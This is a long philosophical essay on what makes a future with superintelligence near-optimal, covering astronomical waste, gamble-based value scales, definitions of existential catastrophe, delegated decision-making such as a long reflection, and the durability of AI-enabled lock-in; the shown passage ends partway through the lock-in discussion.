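# What Makes a Future Great: Near-Optimal Use of Superintelligence and the Long-Run Use of Reachable Matter

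## The claim and the ideas behind it

Philosophers who study the long-term future ask what would make one distant future better than another, and what people alive now could do about it. Part of that work concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Suppose someone builds such a system and it reliably does what they want. What they want then matters a great deal, and so does how much the world loses if they want something merely good.

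Zach Stein-Perlman (2021), in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, approached this through an imaginary bargain called Earthly Utopia. Under its terms, human civilisation lasts on Earth for ten billion years, and almost every life is better than the best life anyone has lived so far, in a world of learning, freedom, beauty, deep relationships and harmony with nature. However, "we may never use resources outside our solar system". The natural reading is a ban, because a bargain involves giving something up, though "may" could also express a mere possibility.

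Stein-Perlman predicts that today's elites, and almost any other group of humans, would overwhelmingly take the bargain over the status quo, because decision-makers and their institutions overlook unfamiliar sources of value, such as the rest of the universe. He finds this unsurprising, since he thinks the same institutions have badly failed to appreciate the value and the risks of AI. He also predicts that wiser and more thoughtful versions of the same people would probably call the bargain "the worst mistake and the greatest catastrophe ever". He reasons that if an astronomical number of wonderful planets is astronomically better than one, then whoever accepts has traded nearly everything for a very small part of it.

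He offers no survey to support the first prediction, though it is easy to believe. The second is harder to use as evidence, because a wise person's answer to the bargain depends on whether many planets really are so much better than one. We cannot show that they are by imagining what wise people would say. The bargain is more useful as an illustration of how much could be at stake.

A commenter called MaxRa told Stein-Perlman that Earthly Utopia, a civilisation confined to Earth, is an unlikely end point. Most visions of humanity's future include expansion into space, MaxRa argued, and people who think seriously about the long term tend to want to make the most of it. Stein-Perlman agreed that Earthly Utopia will not happen. He had in mind less clear-cut failures, in which choices that look excellent by ordinary standards rule out much better futures, or the choices that lead to the best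 futures look too strange to win enough support. He attributed the views of people who think seriously about the long term to selection, since most of those who have taken up the subject so far were already inclined that way.

### The claim in two parts

The post contains a definition and a thesis, and a reader can accept either without the other.

By the definition, a use of superintelligence is "great" if its expected value is close to the best we could achieve, and a future is great if it involves such a use. "The best we could achieve" means roughly what we would get if we were thoughtful, wise, coordinated and successful by our own standards. How close a use must be to count as great depends on a scale of value, which later writers supplied.

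Stein-Perlman holds that, given reasonable normative and empirical assumptions, whether a future is great depends almost entirely on what we eventually do with most of the matter we can reach in the universe, and hardly at all on the near future or the fate of Earth. He allows for one possible exception, acausal trade, a speculative kind of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict one another. Such trade might create value without any settlement of space.

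The definition does not mention stars, so someone who thinks a single flourishing planet already achieves nearly all the possible good can accept the definition, reject the thesis, and call Earthly Utopia great. The disagreement is therefore entirely about the assumptions, which Stein-Perlman does not spell out, although he says some of his conclusions hold without them.

The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed" at the top, with no reason given. The thesis still needs examining on its merits because closely related claims appear in a larger literature, before and after 2021.

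### The terms

In this argument, an aligned superintelligence is one that does what its controller wants. The controller is the person, state or body whose instructions it follows. Stein-Perlman thinks this will most likely be a state, a group of states or a new international organisation. The instructions may still be bad, and he expects an aligned system to serve its controller rather than promote the preferences of humanity at large.

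Expected value matters here because no controller can be sure how a plan will turn out. The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Whether refusing the bargain has a higher expected value than accepting it depends mostly on how much more a civilisation spread over many stars would be worth than Earthly Utopia, as some invented figures show. Suppose the larger civilisation would be worth a billion times as much, and that refusing leaves a 1% chance of getting it and a 99% chance of nothing. Refusing then has ten million times the expected value of accepting. If the larger civilisation were worth only twice as much, refusing would have the higher expected value only if the chance of getting it were above 50%.

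An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which, so it fixes the ratio. The best-known one for this purpose is the total view, which holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it. On this view, a thousand planets with equal wellbeing are a thousand times as good as one, and Stein-Perlman's conditional follows almost immediately, provided people can reach the other planets and live well there. Other axiologies give smaller ratios, and some reverse the ranking. An axiology does not determine what anyone is obliged to do. A person can agree that one outcome is far better than another and still think it wrong to lie or kill to bring it about.

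An existential catastrophe is extinction, or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential (the "X-risk" of the post's title is the risk of one). Because of the second half of this definition, Stein-Perlman can say that most futures with aligned superintelligence would be "wonderful by provincial human standards" but still existential catastrophes. This is an odd use of "catastrophe", since nobody in Earthly Utopia need be unhappy or even aware of a loss. The word can mislead, and a reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one isn't necessarily barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be such a future.

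Lock-in makes a loss permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines it as civilisation entering a state, or the pull of a state, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. The bargain involves lock-in because it includes the word "never". Without that word, a civilisation could spend a few thousand happy years on Earth, then change its mind and travel to other stars.

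### From unused stars to flawed futures

The idea that humanity could survive and still lose almost everything predates the 2021 post. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted the dangers into several classes, which the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page summarises. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", humanity continues but forever loses the potential to enhance itself, for instance because resources run out or social pressure ends technological development.

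A year later, Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that an advanced civilisation could use the energy now going to waste from stars to create worthwhile lives. Even counting only biological humans living around the stars of our own supercluster, he put the loss at over ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. He wrote that this conclusion requires that the value of one person's welfare not shrink because many other happy people exist, and that welfare not count for less because it comes later. Neither condition has to hold perfectly, because it is enough if some significant part of what matters adds up in this way, and a moderate discount on the future changes little. Bostrom thought the result would also hold for someone who values noble character, relationships and beauty as well as pleasure.

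According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, people now typically use the phrase to mean the value lost if expansion fails or is flawed, rather than the value lost if it comes late, which was the subject of Bostrom's paper.

Stein-Perlman's contribution was to apply this to a world in which the usual dangers have passed. He breaks the chance of success into three factors:

P(win) = P(we survive until powerful AI) × P(that AI is aligned) × P(great use)

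Each factor assumes that the earlier ones have gone well. If the first two are each 90% and the last is 10% (again, invented numbers), the product is about 8%, and perfect safety would raise it only to 10%. He calls the last factor the governance problem and distinguishes it from what Bostrom called the political problem, which is how to get whoever gains power from AI to promote the common good. A controller could promote the common good on Earth for ten billion years and still fail Stein-Perlman's test.

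The formula treats success as all or nothing, whereas Forethought's essays treat it as a matter of degree. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates Surviving, the chance that we avoid a future of roughly zero value this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we do. To illustrate, he puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10% of the best feasible future, figures he describes as close to his own views. Removing all risk to survival would then raise the chance of a future worth 10% by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every future in which we survive the best feasible one would add 90 points of value in 80% of cases, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. The multiple depends heavily on the 10%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, and MacAskill concedes that Flourishing is probably harder to influence.

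MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse then argued for the low figure in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). The paper describes a "common-sense utopia", closely resembling Stein-Perlman's bargain, in which a hundred billion people at any one time live free and wonderfully happy lives on an Earth restored to natural paradise. No one is banned from leaving. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future could still fall far short of what is possible. Their first reason is size, since a flourishing galaxy could hold billions of times the value of a civilisation that never left the solar system.

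*Beyond Existential Risk* places these ideas in a longer history. In the late twentieth century, fear of nuclear winter drew attention to human extinction. Bostrom then widened the concern to existential risk. The essay proposes widening it again to include every lock-in that makes the long-run future better or worse, whether or not its effect is drastic.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

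Writers on this subject move quickly between three different questions: where the value of the future lies, what would make that future near-optimal, and what anyone should do now. Answering one settles less about the others than it seems to.

Stein-Perlman's thesis is about where nearly all value lies, and it leaves open how to create that value. It also doesn't imply that places and periods containing little value have little influence. Earth and the next few centuries could contain a tiny share of all the good there will ever be and still determine what happens to the rest. Stein-Perlman believes something like this, since he expects the organisations and ideas that hold power just before superintelligence to determine how we use it.

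How to use the resources is a separate dispute. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if conscious experience is all that matters, the best use might be blissful machines, whereas someone who also values knowledge and friendship could see a universe of such machines as an almost total loss. Some environmentalists, and people who give priority to preventing suffering, might want most of the reachable universe left alone as an eternal nature preserve. They could fully accept the thesis about location and still see the ban in Earthly Utopia as its best feature. MacAskill concludes that we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. He adds that the inquiry does not presuppose moral realism, the view that there are facts about value independent of what anyone thinks. An antirealist can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have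 after ideal reflection.

Neither answer directly settles what to do in practice, as Bostrom's own paper shows. He argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even if every second of delay loses trillions of lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years forfeits at most about one percent of the total, while lowering existential risk by one percentage point saves a full percent. He made reducing that risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for standard utilitarians. For utilitarians who care only about people who exist or will exist anyway, he thought speed could matter more, because it might help people now alive to survive long enough to benefit.

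People who share his view of what is at stake have resisted that advice. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would lock in more authoritarian control and so lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. The world with this government then has an expected value of 95% of what civilisation could otherwise have had, and the world without it has 99%, so minimising existential risk would mean choosing the worse option.

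Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) offers advice that doesn't depend on knowing the ideal end state. A "viatopia" is a halfway stage at which society is already on course for a near-best future, even if nobody can yet say what that future looks like, much as people lost in the wilderness do well to climb to higher ground before they know which way to walk. The essay's provisional list of a viatopia's features includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to coordinate and avoid war, and decisions that keep many futures open. The ban in Earthly Utopia fails to keep many futures open, which is a problem even for someone who has no opinion yet on whether the stars are worth having.

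## How to measure a future against the best one

To call a use of superintelligence great, we need to know how much the best use would achieve and how close another use must come. Stein-Perlman never said how close, and he described what the best use would achieve only in a footnote, as the expected value that a thoughtful, wise, coordinated and successful humanity would reach by "our standards".

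Because the definition concerns expected value, a great use can turn out badly through bad luck. Suppose a controller picks a plan with a 95% chance of a superb outcome and a 5% chance of an accident that destroys everything, and no available plan is better. The plan is a great use even if the accident happens. Since a great future is one that involves a great use, the ruined world would also count as a great future, which can't be the intended meaning. Similarly, a reckless controller who reaches a superb outcome by luck hasn't made a great use. The simplest fix is to apply "great" only to uses and describe outcomes with other words.

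Writers on existential catastrophe face a similar choice between judging events by their actual results and judging them by their expected value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) imagines helping someone cross the road. The small delay changes who is born, which leads a century later to a permanent totalitarian takeover. If we judge by actual results, helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks we could accept that verdict, but she prefers to use expected value.

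Expected value depends on which probabilities we use. If we used the controller's own beliefs, a deluded controller could count as making a great use of superintelligence by being certain that a foolish plan would work. Greaves favours evidential probabilities, meaning how likely each outcome is given the evidence someone has, whatever that person believes. These seem the right choice for judging great uses as well.

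The definition also excludes any future without superintelligence. A civilisation that spread across the galaxies and lived wisely for billions of years, using only modest computers, would not count as "great". This is not a problem when the question is what to do with a superintelligence, but it is another reason to measure outcomes separately.

### What counts as the best

One possible benchmark is the physical maximum, the most value that anyone could get from all reachable matter under the laws of nature. This maximum is hard to identify, as a discussion of the forum post *Good v. Optimal Futures* shows. The post compares a future in which 100 quadrillion people live on Earth over a billion years with much larger futures full of simulated minds, which it treats as optimal. A commenter, athowes, objected that the chance of reaching a mathematical optimum exactly seems to be zero, and suggested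 the word "great" instead. The post's author conceded that the supposed optimum would be much larger if it lasted longer, and that identifying the optimal future may be impossible.

Stein-Perlman's benchmark is less demanding, because even a wise and coordinated humanity would face some uncertainty. Say it would have an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of one half as good. The optimum is then 90% of the best outcome, and a use with an expected value of 85% comes within about 6% of the optimum. (The word "successful" muddies this. If it means that everything works out, the optimum is the best outcome itself.)

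The philosopher Toby Ord has considered a similar benchmark, defining humanity's "potential" as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this as a basis for defining catastrophe. Permanent dictatorships are catastrophes largely because people in them do not follow the best course, so assuming the best conduct excludes the cases we worry about. This objection doesn't affect Stein-Perlman, who uses ideal conduct only to set the top of the scale and then compares actual conduct with it. His difficulty is that nobody knows what ideal conduct would achieve.

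Moorhouse and MacAskill rank all the ways the future could go from worst to best, weight them by probability, and define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile. Only one part in 10,000 of the probability lies above it. They call these probabilities "pseudo-objective", meaning that they belong to an imaginary observer who knows far more than we do but still can't predict chaotic processes. A future could reach this benchmark through good fortune, even if people weren't wise.

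A percentile benchmark has the advantage of being achievable, but it changes when the probabilities change. Suppose humanity signed the Earthly Utopia bargain and the chance of ever using resources outside the solar system fell below one in 10,000. If we calculated the percentile after the signing, a future confined to the solar system would be a best feasible future, and the bargain would look like a great success. We therefore have to fix the benchmark before the choice we are judging. Greaves raises the same problem with the example of a permanent dictatorship that began in 2010 and that everyone has known about ever since. Judged by the probabilities of 2023, the dictatorship counts as no loss, because those probabilities already take it into account. One of Greaves's answers is to use the probabilities from before the dictatorship began.

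Changing the benchmark multiplies every score by the same factor, as long as extinction stays at zero. If the best feasible future has half the value of the physical maximum, a future worth 60% of the best feasible one is worth 30% of the maximum. The ranking of futures stays the same, but a future can cross a threshold such as 50% even though nothing about it has changed.

### By whose standards

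"Our standards" could mean the values we hold now, the values we would hold after careful reflection, or an objective moral truth, if one exists. Present values don't fit Stein-Perlman's argument. He predicts that almost any group of people would gladly accept Earthly Utopia, so by their present standards it may well be close to the best. He worries about outcomes that "wiser versions of ourselves would strongly disapprove of", which suggests he means our values after reflection. Elsewhere he contrasts what we want with what is good, which sounds more like moral truth.

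People may reach different conclusions after reflection, so a reflective standard may produce as many optimums as there are conclusions. As *Good v. Optimal Futures* points out, two people with similar values could disagree completely about a future full of simulated minds. In that case they would be working against each other, since raising the chance of one person's optimum lowers the chance of the other's. If there is an objective truth about which futures are better, a single ranking would apply to everyone, though perhaps no one would discover it or care about it.

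We don't have to settle this to measure a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's method works with any moral view that ranks outcomes and gambles in an orderly way, and it produces a separate scale for each view.

### A scale built from gambles

It isn't obvious what it means for one future to be 50% as good as another. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow an answer from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed how to derive numbers from a person's preferences between gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the method to judgements of which gamble is impartially better, rather than to what anyone wants for themselves. They call a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each a prospect, and they assume that the ranking of prospects obeys four axioms:

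- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it settles everything.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B, provided the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

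A ranking that satisfies all four can be written as numbers. We choose the values of two fixed points, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, and these determine all the other values. Extinction gets 0 and a best feasible future gets 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor, so a world of thriving digital descendants would not count as extinction.

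To find the value of some other future F, compare it with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If F lies between the two fixed points, the gamble is better than F when p is 1 and worse when p is 0. Continuity guarantees a break-even point in between, and independence ensures that there is only one, because a higher chance of the better outcome always makes the gamble better. The value of F is the break-even probability:

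v(F) = p, when F is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction

For example, suppose you judge that a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is exactly as good as a guarantee of F. Then F is worth 0.5, halfway between the two. We can evaluate plans with uncertain outcomes by averaging the values of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A plan with a 40% chance of F and a 60% chance of a future worth 0.1 has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

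The scale extends below 0 and above 1. If a 50-50 gamble between a dystopia and the best feasible future is only as good as extinction, the dystopia is worth −1. On one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative moral views, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, so a risk of it of about one in 10,000 would cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best feasible future. Strictly, any future better than the 99.99th percentile should score above 1, although their definition groups all such futures together as best feasible.

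A low score is a stronger claim than it sounds, which becomes clear when the score is restated as a gamble. Gambles also make disagreements about scores precise, though they don't settle them. In the same illustration, common-sense utopia (the free and happy civilisation on a restored Earth) scores 0.0001 on a view that puts no upper limit on value. Anyone who accepts this score must think that a one-in-5,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports the opposite intuition, that no possible future is good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction.

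They also concern only which prospect is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that you might hope for the gamble and still believe it would be very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

### Thresholds and catastrophes

On this scale, a near-best future, or "eutopia", is one worth at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future is one worth at least 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill attach no special importance to these thresholds. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is as valuable as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second crosses a threshold. A commenter on *Good v. Optimal Futures* similarly questioned any threshold close to the optimum, asking why, if a small shortfall makes no real difference, we shouldn't allow one two or three times as large.

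Bostrom sets a lower threshold and gives no number for it. His rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He requires such a catastrophe to be a "permanent and drastic" loss of potential, so how far an OK outcome can fall short of the best one depends on how we read that phrase.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tests that requirement with a totalitarian regime that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If entering the regime does not count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event we should try to avoid. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition,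 entering the regime is immediately a catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape is another. They call an event that greatly raises expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", and the chance of such an event "existential hope". The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" could be 90%, or perhaps 50%, with value measured relative to a future in which humanity goes painlessly extinct now.

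These percentages resemble the thresholds for near-best and mostly-great futures, but they use a different baseline. Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare the future after an event with the future we could expect before it, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with the best feasible one. Suppose the expected value of our future is 0.1 and we end up with 0.1. We have lost nothing, so there has been no existential catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense, but the future is far from mostly great. An event that raises the expected value from 0.1 to 0.3 is a eucatastrophe, but it still leaves us below the halfway mark.

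Stein-Perlman's claim that most futures with aligned superintelligence are existential catastrophes makes sense only if we compare them with the best we could do. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition in the same way and point out that it turns every failure to achieve a eucatastrophe into a catastrophe. They find this unnatural because we usually think of catastrophes as events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, we don't normally say the planet suffered a catastrophe for billions of years.

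Greaves applies the distinction to space. Settling other planets might be a eucatastrophe, but never settling them might not be a catastrophe, because it isn't an event. An event that made settlement much less likely, such as signing the Earthly Utopia bargain, could be a catastrophe. Whether it was would depend on our prospects at the time. The bargain could be a eucatastrophe for a civilisation that was otherwise almost certain to destroy itself next year.

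### The chance of winning

Stein-Perlman's formula multiplies the chances of survival, alignment and great use to get the chance of winning, so the benefit of raising one factor is proportional to the product of the other two. With the invented figures of 90%, 90% and 10%, an extra percentage point on great use adds 0.81 points to the chance of winning, while an extra point on survival adds only 0.09. *Good v. Optimal Futures* uses the same reasoning with two factors, the chance that humanity reaches safety and the chance that it then takes the optimal path. In its example, working on the first is better only if it is 50 times easier to raise than the second. The author suspects that the chance of taking the optimal path is much harder to change.

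The formula depends on a threshold between winning and losing, which Stein-Perlman does not specify. If a use must reach 90% of the optimum to count as a win, the last factor may be tiny, but if 50% is enough, it could be much larger. The formula also leaves out improvements that fall short of a win or go beyond it. He acknowledges in another footnote that his framing fits to the extent that value is binary, which is disputed.

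*Beyond Existential Risk* offers a formula that doesn't require the assumption. It compares an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money at their disposal:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely ("existential impact"), and the second is the gain from improving the futures that avoid it ("trajectory impact").

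The essay's hypothetical world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving civilisation without that government has a value of 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. But if we count every future worth at least 0.9 as a win, civilisation wins whenever it survives, so the world government raises the chance of winning from 99% to 100% and looks like the better choice. Stein-Perlman's formula helps show that safety is not enough, but it can make the worse policy look better when that policy makes success more certain but less valuable.

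### Where the scale can fail

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe completeness as "a very substantive assumption". You might judge that a future of blissful machines is neither better nor worse than a future of humans with deep friendships and great knowledge. If the two were exactly equal, adding one more happy machine would make the machine future better. But you may still feel unable to rank them after that addition, in which case they would be incomparable rather than equal.

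On such a view, the break-even point can be a range. For example, F might be better than the gamble when the chance of the best feasible future is below 30%, the gamble might be better when the chance is above 70%, and neither might be better in between. We could then give F the range 0.3 to 0.7 instead of a single number. We would know that F is not near-best, but not whether it is mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a proof by the philosopher Erik Carlson that some incomplete views still allow measurement on a ratio scale, so it can make sense to say that one future is twice as good as another even if some futures are incomparable.

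Uncertainty can cause the same problem even when every outcome has a definite value. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, a paper about how to act when we cannot tell whether our actions do more good than harm overall, models this situation with imprecise probabilities and an incomplete ranking. Suppose the evidence supports any probability from 10% to 40% that one plan leads to a near-best future, and any from 20% to 30% that another does. Neither plan clearly has the higher expected value. This is a more serious problem for Stein-Perlman than for Moorhouse and MacAskill's thresholds, because a use can hardly be near-optimal in expectation if there is no highest expected value to compare it with.

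Some moral views conflict with the other axioms. If no amount of happiness can make up for a single life of extreme torture, continuity fails, and a future containing one such life falls infinitely far below zero. Someone who values certainty for its own sake may reject independence, and the number they assign to a future could then vary with the gamble used to measure it. Greaves notes that people who reject expected value can define catastrophe with whatever measure of uncertain prospects they prefer. The gamble scale is less flexible because its numbers come from gambles. Others deny that outcomes can be impartially better or worse at all, so on their view the scale has nothing to measure.

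Even a view that obeys every axiom can give a misleading number. Someone might think the best feasible future contains a billion times as much wellbeing as common-sense utopia, but be cautious about risk and prefer a guarantee of common-sense utopia to a 50-50 gamble on the best feasible future. On their scale, common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.5. That figure combines how much good they see in each future with how they feel about risk, and we cannot recover either one from it.

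Setting extinction as zero also causes difficulties. Greaves points out that some people doubt extinction would be bad, because they prioritize preventing suffering or because of what humans do to other animals. If a view ranks extinction above even the best feasible future, the two fixed points are in the wrong order. Mathematically, any two outcomes of unequal value can serve as fixed points, but "near-best" would then need a new definition.

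Averaging scores across moral views is also risky. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides their confidence equally among three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, but averaging this way treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as mattering equally on all three views, which they call arbitrary. They note that around the 1920s cosmologists began to appreciate that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than previously thought. They find it absurd that, if we always set the best feasible future at 1, this discovery would have cut the weight of the unlimited view, in choices about outcomes of a fixed size, to less than a billionth of what it had been.

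The same discovery helps answer the complaint that a low fraction makes a wonderful future sound worthless. If value grows in proportion to resources, the discovery cut the score of every future confined to Earth by a factor of a billion without making any life in those futures worse. Moorhouse grants that talk of fractions has a "missing mood". He replies that the joy, freedom and discovery in a future that scores close to zero would be entirely real, and could dwarf all the good that humanity has achieved so far. This is a fair answer to anyone who takes a low score to describe how people live. It is less convincing as an answer to someone who cannot believe that a small chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because that comparison is what the low score means.

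## Final uses, delegated uses and whether they last

Nobody can yet say what a near-best future looks like, so a controller who had to pick one on the day superintelligence arrived would be guessing. A final use of superintelligence closes off most other possible futures, but Stein-Perlman thinks the controller can instead leave the choice to a later time or a better judge. In his view, the only immediate problem is how to decide what to do with the universe.

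### Levels of delegation

Stein-Perlman sorts great uses into levels. At level 0, the superintelligence does something great as a final use. Its controller might specify exactly what to build, name something to optimise, or give it a method for working out what to optimise. Stein-Perlman expects these to look similar in practice. For example, a controller who wanted as much knowledge as possible would probably ask the superintelligence what a universe devoted to knowledge would be like, and approving the answer would amount to approving a detailed plan.

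At level 1, the controller delegates to a system that picks a level 0 use and carries it out. The system could be an assembly, a legal procedure or a piece of software. At level 2, the controller delegates to a system that delegates to a level 1 system, and so on. For example, a state might set up a convention whose only job is to design a deliberative body, which then decides what to do with the galaxies. Stein-Perlman accepts any number of levels as long as the chain ends in something great and each handover succeeds "near-certainly" and wastes little time and few resources.

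That requirement is strict, because the losses multiply. Suppose the final use is worth 0.95 on the scale where a best feasible future is worth 1. Each handover succeeds with probability 0.98 and wastes 1% of the value, and a failed handover leaves a future worth nothing. With n handovers, the expected value is:

value of the chain = 0.95 × (0.98 × 0.99)ⁿ

The value is about 0.92 after one handover, 0.894 after two and 0.87 after three, so it falls below the 0.9 threshold for a near-best future at the second handover. To keep the value above the threshold, each handover would have to preserve 98.2% of it if there were three handovers, and 99.5% if there were ten.

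These figures are invented and a little pessimistic. If a failed handover led to a future worth 0.5, the chain of three would be worth almost 0.90. The calculation also assumes that each handover has an independent 2% chance of failing. If a shared flaw meant the handovers could only fail together, the chance that all three succeed would be 98% instead of 94%.

Stein-Perlman's standard is also easier to meet than the 0.9 threshold, because he compares a use with the best we could achieve in expectation. If a wise humanity could do no better than one handover with these losses, the chain of three handovers would reach 94% of the optimum. The realistic alternative may be much worse than one handover or three. If a controller chooses a use directly, with a 10% chance of choosing the one worth 0.95 and a 90% chance of choosing one worth nothing, the expected value is 0.095.

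### Who or what should choose

Stein-Perlman suggests two systems that might choose well, a long reflection and indirect normativity, without defending the details of either.

In a long reflection, humanity makes itself safe and then deliberates, perhaps for a very long time, before it does anything irreversible with the universe. Toby Ord discusses the idea in *The Precipice* (2020). In Stein-Perlman's version, people would probably enhance their own intelligence, ask the superintelligence what various futures would be like, and weigh its arguments. He likes the idea because it might be acceptable to those in power and lead to good decisions. Giving the choice to the United Nations or to all adults might be acceptable too, but he worries that either group would make a major decision before learning enough.

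The main objection is that reflection may not lead to a single conclusion, because the outcome could depend on who takes part and which arguments they hear first. We can't restart human civilisation to test for this, but we could give identical copies of an artificial mind the same arguments in different orders and see whether they agree. A society could also lose interest and stop reflecting early, without regret. MacAskill points out, in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, that most people badly want to survive, but few feel strongly about whether people thousands of years from now have made a subtle moral mistake.

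Indirect normativity means giving an AI a way of finding the right values instead of a list of them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward the best-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, in 2004. Roughly, the AI would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were, and act where those wishes agree. A computer might quickly do the thinking that would take centuries in a long reflection.

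However, the wishes may conflict. Someone would then have to write a rule for combining them and decide whose wishes count, and those choices would settle part of the answer in advance. The result would also be hard to check. If the AI reported that our wiser selves want something that appals us, we couldn't easily tell whether the method had failed or we had more to learn. People in a long reflection can at least follow the steps by which they change their minds.

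MacAskill's alternative is to aim first for viatopia, the halfway stage described earlier. He thinks it would plausibly also allow many moral views and have thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Forethought's lost walkers can tell when they are going uphill, but it's much less clear how a society could tell that it was on course for a future it couldn't describe.

Some of the hardest choices would also come before viatopia. A commenter on MacAskill's post gives the example of legal rights for digital minds. Rights would protect these minds from harm, but the minds could outnumber humans so heavily that humans would lose control. Another commenter replies that many people would still call a world of happy digital minds a flourishing one. Whoever settles this question decides who takes part in the reflection that follows, and probably affects what it concludes.

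### The price of waiting

While people deliberate, stars burn out and the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. But if Bostrom is right that a delay of ten million years forfeits at most about 1% of the value at stake, the average loss is at most about a billionth a year. At that rate, a thousand years of reflection would lose no more than about a millionth, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a best feasible future by more than 0.0001 percentage points. In the earlier example, each handover wastes 1%, which is about the most that ten million years of discussion would lose.

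Danger is a much better reason to hurry than the matter lost by waiting. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year while people reflect, they have only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand years. To keep the total risk below 1%, they would need a yearly risk of about one in 100,000, and even that is ten thousand times the share of matter lost each year. Bostrom's argument that a small cut in existential risk outweighs a long delay therefore supports waiting only where waiting makes us safer or wiser, which rules out a long debate between armed rivals who might attack at any time.

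Reflection therefore requires a good deal of stability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), suggest an institution that resists every change except through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection. They point out that building one might require some of the methods used to lock in a particular set of values. People who want to keep the stars available for a later decision need a way to stop anyone from taking them now.

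The institution does not have to be perfectly stable from the start. Its founders could invest enough to keep it going for a few decades, use those decades to make it last for centuries, and settle more of their values as they became surer of them. This approach would suit a long reflection by all of humanity, but it would equally suit a small group that kept prolonging its rule without ever choosing a moment to make it permanent.

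### Whether any choice can last

Even a wise decision would achieve little if its effects soon disappeared. Stein-Perlman asks us to imagine an intelligent observer forecasting the distant future of Earth. He thinks that for most of history hardly any event would have changed the forecast, but that in the last century some events would have, by affecting the risk of extinction. With superintelligence, people might be able to rule out all but a narrow range of futures.

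Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he concedes that he treated lock-in in a "pretty hand-wavy" way. He had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman.

History offers little encouragement. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the usual causes of collapse needn't apply once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. A world government has no foreign enemies, AI officials don't grow old, and a loyal automated army doesn't mutiny. (Old age may matter less than we might think, since they cite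 an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.)

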